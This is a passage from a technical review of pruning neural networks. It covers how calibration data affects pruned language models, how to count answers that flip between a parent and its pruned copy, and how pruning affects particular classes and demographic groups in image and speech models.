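With C4 as the calibration data, the model lost practically all its ability to program. With MetaMath, it kept about half its maths ability but did worse on the general tests, which involve answering trivia questions and predicting the last word of a passage. Commonsense accuracy varied by only 2.85 points across four calibration sets, including C4 and the equal mixture, so an engineer who checked only that score would have concluded that the choice of text was unimportant.

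Some of the calibration text came from the training portions of the same collections as the tests, which might have favoured the mixture. Xu and colleagues therefore ran a second set of benchmarks that shared no task with the calibration text. The model calibrated on the mixture still retained 64.4% of the parent's performance overall, compared with 44.4% for the one calibrated on C4.

Pruning a model to 60% sparsity in one shot damages it badly whatever the calibration text, and few people would deploy the result. At the more common 50%, calibrating on the mixture retained 79.3% of overall performance on the main benchmarks, compared with 62.1% for C4. At 30%, the figures were 97.9% and 93.3%.

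### Calibration in one language or many

In *M-Wanda*, Choenni and Titov (2025) pruned six multilingual models with Wanda. Their calibration set had the usual 128 sequences, 16 in English and eight in each of 14 other languages. In Llama 3 models of one, three and eight billion parameters, perplexity rose substantially in every language between 45% and 50% sparsity. The rise was largest in underrepresented languages, mostly outside the Indo-European family. English perplexity did not show this rise when they calibrated on English alone. An engineer who calibrates and tests only in English can therefore think 50% sparsity is safe when the model has already become worse at other languages.

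Even with all 15 languages in the sample, pruning the 8B model to 50% sparsity raised its average perplexity from 11.38 to 19.59. On multilingual tasks, the pruned model did no better than the unpruned 3B model.

Choenni and Titov describe two earlier studies that varied the calibration languages at 50% sparsity, one by Zeng and colleagues and one by Kurz and colleagues (*On the Limitations of Language-targeted Pruning*, 2026). Both studies got better results from a mixture of languages.

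Wanda's score may explain why a mixture of languages helps but doesn't fully protect each one. Suppose one of a layer's inputs is active only in Turkish text. With an English-only sample, every weight attached to it scores zero. In Choenni and Titov's sample, eight of the 128 sequences are Turkish. Because squared norms add, the input's norm is $\sqrt{8/128} = 1/4$ of its value in an all-Turkish sample. The weights attached to it therefore get a quarter of the score they would get with that sample, and they are ranked against weights that serve every language.

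Choenni and Titov suspected that averaging over languages dilutes the score in this way. They changed Wanda to favour inputs whose activity differs between languages, and to remove less from layers where activity is similar across languages. Average perplexity on the 8B model fell from 19.59 to 18.57, and from 20.09 to 18.98 on 15 languages absent from the calibration set. These gains recover only a small part of the loss.

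They also tried random subsets of the 15 languages. More varied subsets tended to give better results, and a few beat the full set, so the choice of languages can matter more than their number.

*The Benchmark Illusion* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared English-only calibration with a balanced set for nine languages. The balanced set raised accuracy by about the same amount whether the model answered freely or chose from a list.

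### Pruning for medicine

An engineer who needs a model for only one subject can calibrate on that subject and accept losses elsewhere. In *Enabling On-Device Medical AI Assistants via Input-Driven Saliency Adaptation*, Kallakurik, Humes and colleagues (2025) scored feed-forward neurons on medical text, removed the lowest-scoring ones, and fine-tuned the pruned model on one of two medical datasets.

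One version of Gemma 7B was fine-tuned on MedQuAD, a collection of questions and answers from health authorities. At 50% pruning, its perplexity rose 61% on MedQuAD, from 2.89 to 4.65, and 85% on Medical Meadow, a related medical collection, from 3.64 to 6.74. The pruned model seems to have kept more of its ability on the data it was fine-tuned on than on related medical data.

The opposite pairing doesn't show the same pattern. The perplexity of a version fine-tuned on Medical Meadow rose from 4.20 to 6.43 on that collection but stayed between 3.34 and 3.89 on MedQuAD. The fine-tuning, or a difference in difficulty between the two collections, could therefore explain the uneven loss. Kallakurik and colleagues did not prune a copy using non-medical calibration text, which would have isolated the effect of calibration.

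Accuracy fell within medicine too. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions with four or five options each, the pruned Gemma's score dropped from 38.7% to 22.2%, which is close to guessing. The "50%" label overstates how much of the model was removed, since only feed-forward layers were pruned. The reported parameter count fell from 9.32 billion to 6.59 billion, a cut of 29%.

### Removing half the experts from a coding model

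*Half the Experts, All the Code* (Jha, 2026) tests how much of a mixture-of-experts model is needed for programming. In each of the 40 layers of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a router scores 256 experts for every token and sends the token to the top eight, and one further expert processes every token. Gemma-4-26B-A4B has 30 layers of 128 experts, and its router also picks eight. Most experts are idle for any given token, but all of them have to fit in memory.

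Jha's calibration set was about 12 times the usual size, at 3.15 million tokens. About 70% was programming problems, tool calls and transcripts of software agents, and the rest was general conversation. Jha compared five ways of choosing experts to keep:

- Routing mass adds up the weight that the router gives an expert over the whole sample, which favours busy experts.
- REAP, the score described earlier, averages an expert's router-weighted output over its own tokens.
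- Mean activation norm is REAP without the router weight.
- The contrastive score, Jha's own idea, divides an expert's contribution on coding text by its contribution on general text.
- Random selection serves as a baseline.

The main test was HumanEval+, a set of 164 Python problems. The measure was pass@1, the share of problems that the model solves on its first attempt. With half the experts removed, the scores were:

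| Criterion | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| None (parent model) | 89.0% | 92.7% |
| REAP | 89.6% | 76.2% |
| Routing mass | 87.2% | 89.0% |
| Mean activation norm | 88.4% | 61.0% |
| Contrastive | 20.1% | 64.0% |
| Random | 31.1% | 9.1% |

The best criterion for each model caused no statistically detectable loss. Qwen pruned with REAP scored 0.6 points above its parent (95% confidence interval for the difference from −3.1 to +4.3). Gemma pruned by routing mass scored 3.7 points below its parent (from −7.9 to +0.6), so a loss of several points remains possible.

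REAP was the best criterion on Qwen but not on Gemma, where it lost 16.5 points (interval 11.0 to 22.6) and finished 12.8 points behind routing mass (6.7 to 18.9). With only a quarter of the experts left, REAP still scored 78.7% on Qwen, where routing mass failed completely, but it solved none of the problems on Gemma.

A second benchmark, MBPP+, weakens the claim for Qwen. Of the 378 problems, the REAP-pruned model failed 26 that the parent had solved and solved nine that the parent had failed, a net loss of 4.5 points (interval 1.6 to 7.7). Gemma pruned with routing mass lost only 0.8 points, with an interval from a loss of 3.7 to a gain of 2.4.

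The contrastive score did badly because it discards experts that matter equally for code and conversation. According to Jha, these experts handle what all text requires, including syntax and formatting.

Perplexity was a seriously misleading headline metric for random selection on Qwen. On unseen code it improved from 5.38 to 4.82, while pass@1 fell by 57.9 points (interval 50.0 to 65.8). Jha points out that a perplexity test supplies the correct text before each token, so one mistake cannot lead to the next. When the pruned model writes code by itself, its mistakes build up and it falls into repetition. This explains how perplexity could fail to reflect the damage, but not why it improved. On Gemma, random selection nearly tripled code perplexity, from 12.2 to 33.9.

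Outside coding, Jha measured only perplexity on general chat. Perplexity rose from 5.20 to 12.00 for Qwen with REAP, and from 26.3 to 91.9 for Gemma with routing mass. Jha did not test factual recall, other languages or refusal of dangerous requests, and does not claim that the pruned models are safe general assistants. These increases suggest heavy losses, but the random-selection result is a reason not to use them to estimate how much any particular ability declined.

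Most of the experiments used a single calibration mix, so they don't show how much a different mix would have changed the results. Jha also tried calibrating Qwen on the parent model's own answers, with a quarter of the experts kept, and this raised HumanEval+ from 78.7% to 81.7%. Another variant reserved places for the experts most active on general text and reached 82.9%. HumanEval+ has only 164 problems, so gains this small are hard to distinguish from noise.

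Jha also checked whether this smaller model failed problems because pruning had deleted the experts needed for them. The parent had sent only 1.0 percentage point more of its router weight to the deleted experts on problems the smaller model failed than on problems the smaller model solved (interval −0.7 to +2.6), so the damage seems to be spread across the whole model.

Jha recommends that anyone who only needs to save memory quantize to three bits per weight before removing any experts. The full Qwen at about three bits (17.1 GB) beat the half-pruned version at eight bits (19.75 GB) by 4.8 points on MBPP+ and was level with it on HumanEval+. At about 13 GB, where the full model needed two-bit quantization, the pruned model beat one of two such versions on HumanEval+ and was level with the other.

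### Why some studies find little effect

Several experiments suggest that the calibration text hardly matters. *LaCo* (2024) describes a method that shrinks a model by merging whole layers and calibrates on ten sentences. At 27% compression, Llama 2 7B scored 64.1% on a set of yes-or-no questions after calibration on Wikipedia, and between 63.8% and 64.3% after calibration on each of three samples from a collection of books. *Frequency Matters* (2026) tested Wanda at 25% sparsity with five kinds of text. In one set of runs, the model scored 75.7% on grade-school maths problems when calibrated on maths and 76.6% when calibrated on ordinary language-modelling text.

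Low sparsity explains part of this. When pruning removes a quarter of a model's weights, enough of the weights may be redundant that most reasonable calibration samples preserve the important ones. Xu and colleagues found that their mixture's advantage over C4 grew from 4.6 points at 30% sparsity to 18.8 at 60%.

The effect of calibration data also depends on the pruning method. A method that removes whole layers has only a few dozen options, and different calibration samples often lead to the same choice. *From LLMs to LRMs* (2026) reports that ShortGPT, which deletes layers, removed the same ones whatever the calibration data, while SliceGPT, which narrows the matrices inside the layers, was highly sensitive to the data.

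SparseGPT depends on the calibration sample more than Wanda does, probably because it also uses the sample to adjust the remaining weights. At 60% sparsity on LLaMA-3.1-8B, Xu and colleagues found that the best and worst sets differed by 18.8 points with SparseGPT and 4.4 with Wanda. But the sample can matter with Wanda too. On Qwen2.5-7B, the equal mixture beat C4 by 13.9 points.

Average scores can hide how much the choice of calibration data affects particular abilities. With Wanda on LLaMA-3.1-8B, four calibration sets, each drawn from a single source, came within 0.92 points of each other in overall retention but differed by about seven points on both general ability and code. *Revisiting Large Language Model Pruning using Neuron Semantic Attribution* (2025) similarly reports that changing the calibration set had little effect on recognising paraphrases but a large effect on classifying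 sentiment.

Perplexity and task accuracy can also rank the same models differently. *GRASPrune* (2026) compares three calibration corpora on LLaMA-2 7B. Perplexity on the Penn Treebank was 14.9 after calibration on that corpus and 48.2 after calibration on Wikipedia text. Average accuracy on five tasks, however, was slightly higher with the Wikipedia text, at 61.4% against 58.6%.

In the first broad study of the question, *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning*, Williams and Aletras (2023) concluded that calibration data can substantially influence a compressed model. Xu and colleagues, however, cite the same study for its modest differences in average accuracy at sparsities up to 50%. A small effect on average commonsense accuracy at 25% sparsity does not mean the effect on code at 50% will also be small.

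### Choosing and documenting a calibration set

The safest starting point is to list the languages and tasks that the pruned model must still handle and include some calibration text for each. Equal shares are a sensible default. Xu and colleagues found that small departures from equal shares changed overall retention by at most 1.5 points. A mixture weighted much more heavily towards code kept more coding ability than the equal one (59.8% against 52.3%) but much less maths ability (21.8% against 37.8%).

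For an ordinary language model, 128 calibration sequences are usually enough, though dividing them among 15 languages leaves only about eight for each. A mixture of experts needs enough text to reach every expert. Even with 3.15 million tokens, Jha found that a handful of Gemma's 3,840 experts received none.

If no suitable calibration text is available, the parent model can generate it. Xu and colleagues prompted the parent model for samples of each ability, then filtered out samples that were repetitive or had unusual perplexity. At 60% sparsity with SparseGPT, the generated text came close to the mixture of real text on LLaMA-3.1-8B (57.1% against 58.8% overall) and slightly beat it on Qwen2.5-7B (75.8% against 74.0%).

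The calibration text should not contain the test questions. Jha searched for runs of 13 words shared between the two and found them in nine of the 164 HumanEval+ problems. Pruning several times with different draws from the same source also helps show how much the result depends on chance. Across three draws, Choenni and Titov measured an average perplexity of 19.37 with a spread of 0.27, so a difference of 0.1 between two calibration sets could easily be due to chance.

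Williams and Aletras advise releasing the calibration text itself. Many researchers publish only the code that samples it, but the same random seed can select different text with another software version or platform. If the text is private, the model's documentation can still give its source, the number and length of the sequences, and the share of each language and subject. A user who finds the pruned model weak in Turkish can then check whether the calibration set contained any Turkish text.

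## Comparing the pruned model with its parent on each example, class and group

If a network and its pruned copy each get 24% of a test set wrong, one can be right where the other is wrong on anywhere from 0 to 48% of the items, depending on how much their errors overlap. An engineer can calculate the actual figure from the item-by-item results behind the two scores, without collecting new data.

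### Counting lost and gained answers

Each test item falls into one of four cells:

| | Pruned model right | Pruned model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Parent right | $d$ | $b$ (lost) |
| Parent wrong | $c$ (gained) | $a$ |

With $N$ items, accuracy changes by $(c-b)/N$. The flip rate, $(b+c)/N$, is the share of items that only one of the two models gets right. Accuracy stays the same whenever $b$ equals $c$, however large both are.

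The statistician McNemar devised a test for paired results like these in 1947. It ignores the items on which the models agree. If pruning made the model neither better nor worse, a flip would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, so $b$ and $c$ should differ only by chance. The test statistic is

$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} .$$

On a test of 10,000 items, a pruned model might get 300 items wrong that its parent got right, and 260 right that its parent got wrong. Accuracy falls by only 0.4 percentage points, although 560 items have changed between right and wrong. McNemar's statistic is $40^2/560 \approx 2.86$, which gives a p-value of about 0.09, so the fall in accuracy is not significant at the usual 5% threshold.

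Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend an exact one-sided version that tests only for losses. On these counts it gives a p-value of almost exactly 0.05, so an engineer should choose which version to use before seeing the results. Both versions are far more sensitive than a test that treats the two accuracies as independent samples. For two models near 76% accuracy, wrongly assuming independence gives a standard error of 0.60 points for the difference, while the paired calculation gives 0.24.

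A non-significant result doesn't prove that the models are equally accurate, because a small test can miss a real difference. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) recommends choosing a margin in advance and checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the change in accuracy lies inside it. In the example, the interval runs from −0.79 to −0.01 points, which supports a claim that the pruned model is within one point of its parent, but not within half a point.

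The number of items this takes depends on the flip rate $f$ and the margin $m$:

$$n \approx \frac{6.18\, f}{m^2} .$$

If the true difference is zero and the margin is one percentage point, an 80% chance of confirming equivalence requires about 3,460 items at a flip rate of 5.6% and about 13,000 at a flip rate of 21%. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model matched its original, and none came with a numerical margin set in advance.

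### How many answers flip in practice

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) introduced flips as a measure for compressed language models. Most of its evidence concerns quantization. Across six schemes and seven tasks, accuracy mostly changed by less than two points, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Only one scheme, which quantized only the weights, to 8 bits, caused almost no flips.

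Their pruning tests covered fewer models and tasks but showed the same pattern. As Wanda removed more of Llama 2 13B's weights, accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, barely changed while flips rose steadily. Flips also rose almost in proportion to the number of final layers removed.

Kübler and colleagues measured a larger effect in a version of Llama 3.1 8B that its developers had pruned to the 2:4 pattern and then trained by distillation. Accuracy over six benchmarks fell by 2.59 points. On about 11.8% of the items, the parent was right and the pruned model was wrong, while on 9.2% the reverse was true.

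| Model and test | Change | Accuracy | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B chat, MMLU (Dutta and colleagues) | 8-bit weights | −0.01 points | 0.26% |
| Llama 2 70B chat, MMLU (Dutta and colleagues) | 4-bit quantization | −0.78 | 5.65% |
| Llama 2 7B chat, physical reasoning (Dutta and colleagues) | 4-bit quantization | 0.00 | 6.09% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, six benchmarks (Kübler and colleagues) | none, second run | +0.02 | 1.31% |
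| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, six benchmarks (Kübler and colleagues) | 8-bit weights and activations | +0.04 | 8.71% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, six benchmarks (Kübler and colleagues) | 8-bit attention and its stored values | −0.79 | 9.03% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, six benchmarks (Kübler and colleagues) | 2:4 pruning and distillation | −2.59 | 20.99% |

Some flips have nothing to do with compression. When Kübler and colleagues ran the same unmodified model twice, 1.3% of the items flipped. Changing the serving software or the hardware raised this to as much as 2.8%. These flips happen because computers round the results of 16-bit arithmetic, and the rounding depends on the order in which the hardware adds numbers. An engineer should therefore run the parent twice and use the flips between the two runs as a baseline.

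Kübler and colleagues reject the flip rate as a test of damage. Two of their 8-bit models had nearly the same flip rate, about 9%, but only one had become measurably less accurate. Flips therefore don't show whether a model got worse. Both models still flipped far more answers than a rerun does, which matters to anyone who wants a drop-in replacement.

Singh gathered 1,707 comparisons between quantized models and their originals from public records. The median flip rate was 12.0%, and the median accuracy change was 2.2 points. Accuracy was identical in 145 comparisons, but 128 of these contained flips. In the most extreme case, the quantized model lost 34 correct answers and gained 34 others on a set of 198 questions. The records don't include pruned models.

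### Why gains nearly balance losses

Random damage seems likely to spoil many more answers than it corrects. On a question with four options, any change to a right answer makes it wrong, but only one of the three possible changes to a wrong answer makes it right.

Dutta and colleagues explain the balance by the top margin, the gap in probability between a model's first and second choices. When the gap is small, a slight disturbance can swap them. On MMLU, Llama 2 70B chat had an average margin of 0.76 on questions it got right and 0.43 on those it got wrong, so its wrong answers were easier to change. After 4-bit quantization, 5.0% of the right answers changed, compared with 13.2% of the wrong ones.

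The parent had answered 63.2% of the questions correctly, so the pruned model lost about 3.2 points. On another 4.9% of the questions, the pruned model replaced the parent's wrong answer with a different one. About half of these new answers were correct, which gained back 2.4 points. That is better than the one in three expected by chance, because the remaining options weren't equally likely.

Many flips are therefore on questions that the parent had nearly answered differently. Some of the lost and gained answers were just lucky guesses by the model that got them right. But the margin doesn't fully explain which answers flip. *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression* (2026) reports that facts which survive random damage to a model also tend to survive compression, even after allowing for the margin and for how common the answer is. The median partial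 rank correlations were 0.51 to 0.63 for three compression methods.

### What a flip costs

A flip count weights all losses equally and only works for questions with a right answer. For ordinary text, one can give both models the same passage and count the positions where their most likely next tokens differ.

Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, did this for 802 altered copies of 19 models. The alterations included magnitude pruning, Wanda, SparseGPT and the removal of layers. The share of changed tokens was close to the total variation between the two models' predictions, which at one position is

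$$\text{TV} = \tfrac12 \sum_v |p(v) - q(v)| ,$$

where $p(v)$ and $q(v)$ are the probabilities that the parent and the altered copy give to token $v$. If the parent gives two tokens 0.6 and 0.4 and the copy gives them 0.5 each, the total variation is 0.1. Averaged over a text, an average total variation of 0.1 corresponded to about 10% of tokens changing. The median ratio of changed tokens to total variation was 1.05.

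Researchers more often report a different distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Felicio found that it works well for ranking compressed copies of one model on one text. In comparisons across different models and texts, the divergence was lower for the copy with more changed tokens 11% of the time, compared with 1% for total variation.

Neither number measures how the changes affect accuracy. Felicio compared two pruned copies of Gemma 3 4B on grade-school maths problems. The copies had nearly the same share of changed tokens, but the one pruned by magnitude lost 33.3 points of accuracy, while the one pruned with Wanda gained 4.8.

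Dutta and colleagues point out that gains and losses can cancel out in perplexity, as they can in accuracy. If pruning doubled the probability of half the correct tokens in a text and halved it for the rest, perplexity would not change.

### Thirty trainings of each image classifier

A flip count compares one parent with one pruned copy. Training is partly random, so another parent trained the same way would produce different flips. Hooker and colleagues looked for effects that recur across training runs. For each level of sparsity, they trained 30 networks from random starting weights, removing the smallest weights during training, and compared them with 30 unpruned networks.

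They did this with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10's ten classes, and a ResNet-18 that classified CelebA's celebrity photographs as blond or not blond. They then ran two analyses.

The first looked for classes that pruning affects more or less than average:

1. For every network, subtract its overall accuracy from its accuracy on the class.
2. Compare the 30 results from pruned networks with the 30 from unpruned ones, using Welch's t-test, which measures whether two averages differ by more than chance.
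3. Flag the class if the p-value is 0.05 or less.

The second looked for single images. For image $i$, let $y^M_{i,0}$ be the label that the 30 unpruned networks choose most often, and $y^M_{i,t}$ the most frequent choice of the networks pruned to sparsity $t$. The image is a pruning identified exemplar, or PIE, if

$$y^M_{i,0} \neq y^M_{i,t} .$$

The true label plays no part, so a PIE can be a loss, a gain or a change from one wrong answer to another. Hooker and colleagues also ran both analyses on three kinds of quantized network. The results for ImageNet were:

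| Version | Top-1 accuracy | Classes flagged (of 1,000) | PIEs (of 50,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% sparsity | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% sparsity | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% sparsity | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% sparsity | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit floating point (float16) | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit, dynamic range | 76.10% | 144 | 2,193 |
| 8-bit, fixed point | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

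Some of the flagged classes did better than average after pruning, but the average relative loss was larger than the average relative gain. Hooker and colleagues conclude that pruning sacrifices a small subset of classes to preserve overall accuracy. This conclusion fits their results at 30% or 50% sparsity better than those at 90%, where they flagged most of the classes.

The effect was smaller on CIFAR-10. The researchers never flagged more than two of its ten classes, and only 216 of its 10,000 test images were PIEs at 90% sparsity. They suggest that the network had more weights than such a simple task needed. On CelebA, 16% of test images were PIEs at 90% sparsity.

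### How much of the effect is noise

With 1,000 classes and a 5% threshold, the test would flag about 50 classes even if pruning affected them all equally. Hooker and colleagues did not correct for this. The 68 classes flagged at 30% sparsity are only slightly more than expected by chance.

The float16 networks provide a second check, because storing weights in 16 bits instead of 32 changes a network very little. Accuracy fell by 0.03 points, yet 58 classes were flagged and 2,019 images were PIEs. Each method had its own set of 30 independently trained networks, so these figures mostly reflect chance differences between sets.

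By that standard, the 1,819 PIEs at 30% sparsity are no evidence that pruning had an effect. At 50% sparsity, the class result is clear, but there are only 174 more PIEs than for float16. At 90%, chance can't explain either the 3,117 additional PIEs relative to float16 (about 6% of the test set) or the 637 flagged classes.

At 90% sparsity, the class test could also flag classes even if pruning raised every class's error by the same proportion. Overall error rose from 23.3% to 27.4%, or by about 17%. If every class's error had risen by that proportion, an easy class with 5% error would have lost 0.9 points of accuracy and a hard one with 50% error would have lost 8.7. Both differ from the average loss of 4.1 points, so the test would flag both if enough networks were trained. Any weaker network might show this pattern. A set of unpruned networks with 72.6% accuracy would show how much of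 it is specific to pruning, but the study had no such control.

How pruning compares with quantization depends on whether the networks are matched on size or accuracy. Hooker and colleagues found that 8-bit storage, which takes a quarter of the original space, affected far fewer classes than pruning 70% or 90% of the weights, so it makes sense to try quantization first when memory is the constraint. At similar accuracy, the difference nearly disappears. The 8-bit dynamic-range networks and the 50%-sparse ones both had 2,193 PIEs, with 144 and 170 flagged classes respectively.

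### What PIEs look like

Hooker and colleagues showed 1,230 ImageNet images to 85 volunteers, without telling them which were PIEs. The volunteers recorded these properties:

| Property | PIEs | Other images |
|---|---|---|
| Label wrong or inadequate | 20.05% | 8.90% |
| Several objects in the picture | 59.15% | 39.53% |
| Closely similar classes, such as rock crab and fiddler crab | 43.55% | 8.9% |
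| Drawing, sculpture or other abstract form | 5.76% | 3.43% |
| Blurred, overlaid with text or otherwise corrupted | 13.72% | 14.37% |

A changed answer therefore means little for many PIEs. If a photograph shows both a canoe and a paddle, 16 of the unpruned networks might choose "canoe" and 14 "paddle". Among the pruned networks, one changed vote produces a tie and a second makes the image a PIE, although both answers are reasonable.

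The unpruned networks were also less accurate on PIEs. Their accuracy was 39.8% on PIEs identified at 90% sparsity, compared with 81.2% on the remaining images, and 26.2% on PIEs identified at 30% sparsity. This fits the float16 comparison. At low sparsity, PIEs are mostly images that the unpruned networks already classified unreliably, and heavier pruning adds some that those networks classified more accurately.

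Still, about four-fifths of the PIEs had an adequate label, and telling two similar classes apart may be what a user needs. The list of PIEs is useful as a set of images for a person to inspect. Few engineers can run 60 trainings to produce such a list, but anyone with one parent model and one pruned copy can inspect the lost answers in the same way.

### Errors by sex and age

Overall accuracy barely changes when a model gets worse on a small group of people. If a group makes up 2% of the test set and its accuracy drops by ten points, that lowers overall accuracy by only 0.2 points.

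Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, returned to the CelebA classifier to look at such groups. Pruning to 95% sparsity lowered its overall accuracy from 94.73% to 93.39%. They reported the relative increase in each group's error rates. Converted to rates before and after pruning, their results are:

| Group | All errors | Non-blond people labelled blond | Blond people missed |
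|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 2.4% → 3.0% | 0.9% → 1.4% | 62.7% → 67.9% |
| Women | 7.2% → 8.9% | 4.1% → 4.4% | 19.1% → 26.8% |
| Younger people | 5.2% → 6.2% | 2.6% → 2.7% | 21.4% → 28.6% |
| Older people | 5.7% → 7.8% | 3.2% → 4.3% | 24.5% → 33.1% |

The rate of false positives, non-blond people whom the network labelled blond, rose by 49.5% for men and 6.3% for women. Because the rates were small to begin with, these relative increases amount to about 0.5 percentage points for men and 0.3 for women.

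The other columns don't show the same disadvantage for men. The share of blond people the network missed rose more among women than among men, by both measures, and total errors rose by about a quarter for each sex. Older people's error rates, by contrast, rose more than younger people's in all three columns.

Hooker and colleagues link the result to representation, because blond men make up only 0.85% of the training photographs, compared with 14% for blond women. This explanation fits the unpruned network, which already missed nearly two-thirds of blond men. It fits the false positives less well, because they occur among men who aren't blond, who are common in the collection.

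### Why a smaller group can lose more

Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, offer a mathematical explanation. They measure the damage to group $a$ by its excessive loss $R(a)$, the group's loss after pruning minus its loss before. "Loss" here means the error measure that training minimises. If $\Delta$ is the distance between the old and new lists of weights, they prove that

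$$R(a) \le \lVert g_a \rVert\, \Delta + \tfrac12 \lambda_a \Delta^2 + O(\Delta^3) .$$

The first term contains $g_a$, the gradient of the group's loss. The second contains $\lambda_a$, the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian, which is the maximum curvature of the loss in any direction. The last term includes everything of third order and above.

Training brings the slope of the total loss to zero, but not the slope for each group. Suppose group A supplies 90% of the data and group B 10%. At the minimum, $0.9\, g_A + 0.1\, g_B = 0$, so B's gradient is nine times as long as A's and points the opposite way. Let the lengths be 0.02 and 0.18, and let the curvatures be 1 and 3. Leaving out the third-order term, the bounds are:

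| Distance $\Delta$ | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 + 0.125 = 0.135 | 0.09 + 0.375 = 0.465 |
| 1 | 0.02 + 0.5 = 0.52 | 0.18 + 1.5 = 1.68 |

Heavier pruning moves the weights further and widens the gap between the bounds. Tran and colleagues also show that a group's curvature can be large when the network makes many errors on the group or is unsure about its members. For a yes-or-no classifier that outputs probability $f$, the curvature depends on this uncertainty through the factor $f(1-f)$, which is 0.25 at $f = 0.5$ and about 0.01 at $f = 0.99$. So the people most at risk from pruning are those near the boundary between the two answers, like the questions with a small top margin.

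The upper bound shows that B is exposed to larger changes in loss than A, but not that pruning must harm B. Because the two gradients point in opposite directions, a small change in the weights that raises one group's loss lowers the other's, and the gradients alone don't determine which group benefits. At high sparsity, the weights also move so far that the neglected third-order term may dominate.

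Tran and colleagues found the expected pattern when they trained a ResNet-18 to classify faces by ethnicity and then removed its smallest weights. Accuracy for white people, who made up 42% of the data, held steady and even rose at high sparsity. Accuracy for the smallest group, a mixed category with 7% of the data, started much lower and dropped sharply.

### When pruning does not increase bias

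Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023), in *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, found that removing 90 to 95% of the weights of a ResNet-18 trained on CelebA did not significantly increase any of their bias measures. Between 95% and 99.5% sparsity, bias grew for some attributes, as did the share of uncertain predictions.

Their main measure, bias amplification, concerns attributes that are more common in one group. If women make up 60% of the people who wear earrings but 65% of those the network labels as wearing them, the amplification is 0.05.

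Unlike Hooker and colleagues, they ranked weights across the whole network instead of within each layer, and they trained for a relatively long time. Their pruned networks were slightly more accurate than the unpruned ones, with 91.5% accuracy at 99% sparsity against 90.4% without pruning. Part of the damage in the earlier work may therefore have come from its training and pruning methods.

Training one network on all 40 CelebA attributes also led to much less bias than training a separate network for a single attribute. In unpruned networks, bias amplification by sex for the attribute "oval face" was 0.04 with joint training and 0.15 with separate training. The bias present before pruning can therefore be larger than any that moderate pruning would add.

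The two sets of results measure different things, so they don't directly contradict each other. If pruning made a network miss a tenth of the earring wearers it used to find, among men and women alike, error rates would rise for both groups but the amplification wouldn't change. Iofinova and colleagues chose the amplification measure partly because a general tendency to under-predict rare attributes doesn't affect it.

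### Recent results on speech and summaries

The clearest recent case of results getting worse for one group while the average improves comes from speech recognition. In *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026) connected Whisper large, a speech encoder with 32 layers, to a language model, then removed layers from the top of the encoder. After each cut, they retrained the small network that joins the encoder to the language model. They measured word error rate, roughly the number of transcription mistakes per hundred words spoken.

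| Speakers | Unpruned | 2 layers removed | 8 layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 21.6% | 21.1% | 37.6% |
| Black | 27.2% | 28.1% | 51.0% |
| Native American | 21.5% | 19.0% | 33.5% |
| Asian | 13.7% | 13.1% | 26.5% |
| Native Hawaiian | 13.4% | 13.7% | 31.4% |

Removing two layers improved the overall error rate but raised the rate for Black speakers by 0.9 points (p = 0.009). Anyone choosing by the overall figure would have preferred the pruned model. In smaller versions of Whisper, the first cut raised the overall error rate too, so the damage was visible in the overall figure.

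The 0.9-point rise is weaker evidence than its p-value suggests. Kolluri and colleagues trained each version once, and their test accounts for the choice of recordings but not for random variation between training runs. They also compared seven ethnic groups, and a simple correction for seven tests raises the p-value to about 0.06.

At eight layers, the gap in error rate between Black and Asian speakers had grown from 13.5 to 24.5 points. The ratio between the two rates hardly changed, going from 1.99 to 1.92, because both rates had roughly doubled. A study should report both the gap and the ratio, since a user with twice as many mistakes to correct may care more about the gap.

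Pruning widened some gaps between groups but not others. The gap between male and female speakers grew from 3.3 to 11.1 points, but the age gap narrowed because the error rate for the oldest speakers, which was the highest to begin with, rose most slowly. Differences between accents in a second collection of recordings did not clearly widen. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey, also describes results in both directions. One study found that pruning rows of weights reduced bias in speech representations. Another found that removing more than half the weights of a system that detects spoken keywords could sharply widen the gap between women and men.

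*Less Is More?* (2025) reports that fairness generally fell as sparsity rose in language models that summarise political tweets and product reviews. Most models pruned by magnitude got significantly worse beyond 20% sparsity, while pruning with Wanda gave steadier results.

### How many test items a group needs

The sample-size formula for a whole test set applies to each group separately. If a pruned model flips 21% of a group's answers, an engineer needs about 3,240 items from that group to show that the model's accuracy on it is within two points of the parent's. With 200 items, the smallest margin the engineer could expect to confirm is about eight points.

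Testing many groups also brings back the problem of chance findings. With 20 groups and a 5% threshold, a false alarm is likely even if pruning affects none of them. An engineer can name the few most important groups before testing, or use a stricter threshold for every group. A group flagged in one pruned copy is worth checking in a second copy, pruned from another training run or with another calibration sample.

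## Testing a pruned image classifier on corrupted and unfamiliar images

Most of the comparisons so far used test data from the same source as the training data. A pruned classifier that matches the unpruned model on such data may not match it under distribution shift, for example on blurred, noisy or badly lit pictures. An engineer can check this by running both models on images that differ from the training data in a known way.

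### Test sets for distribution shift

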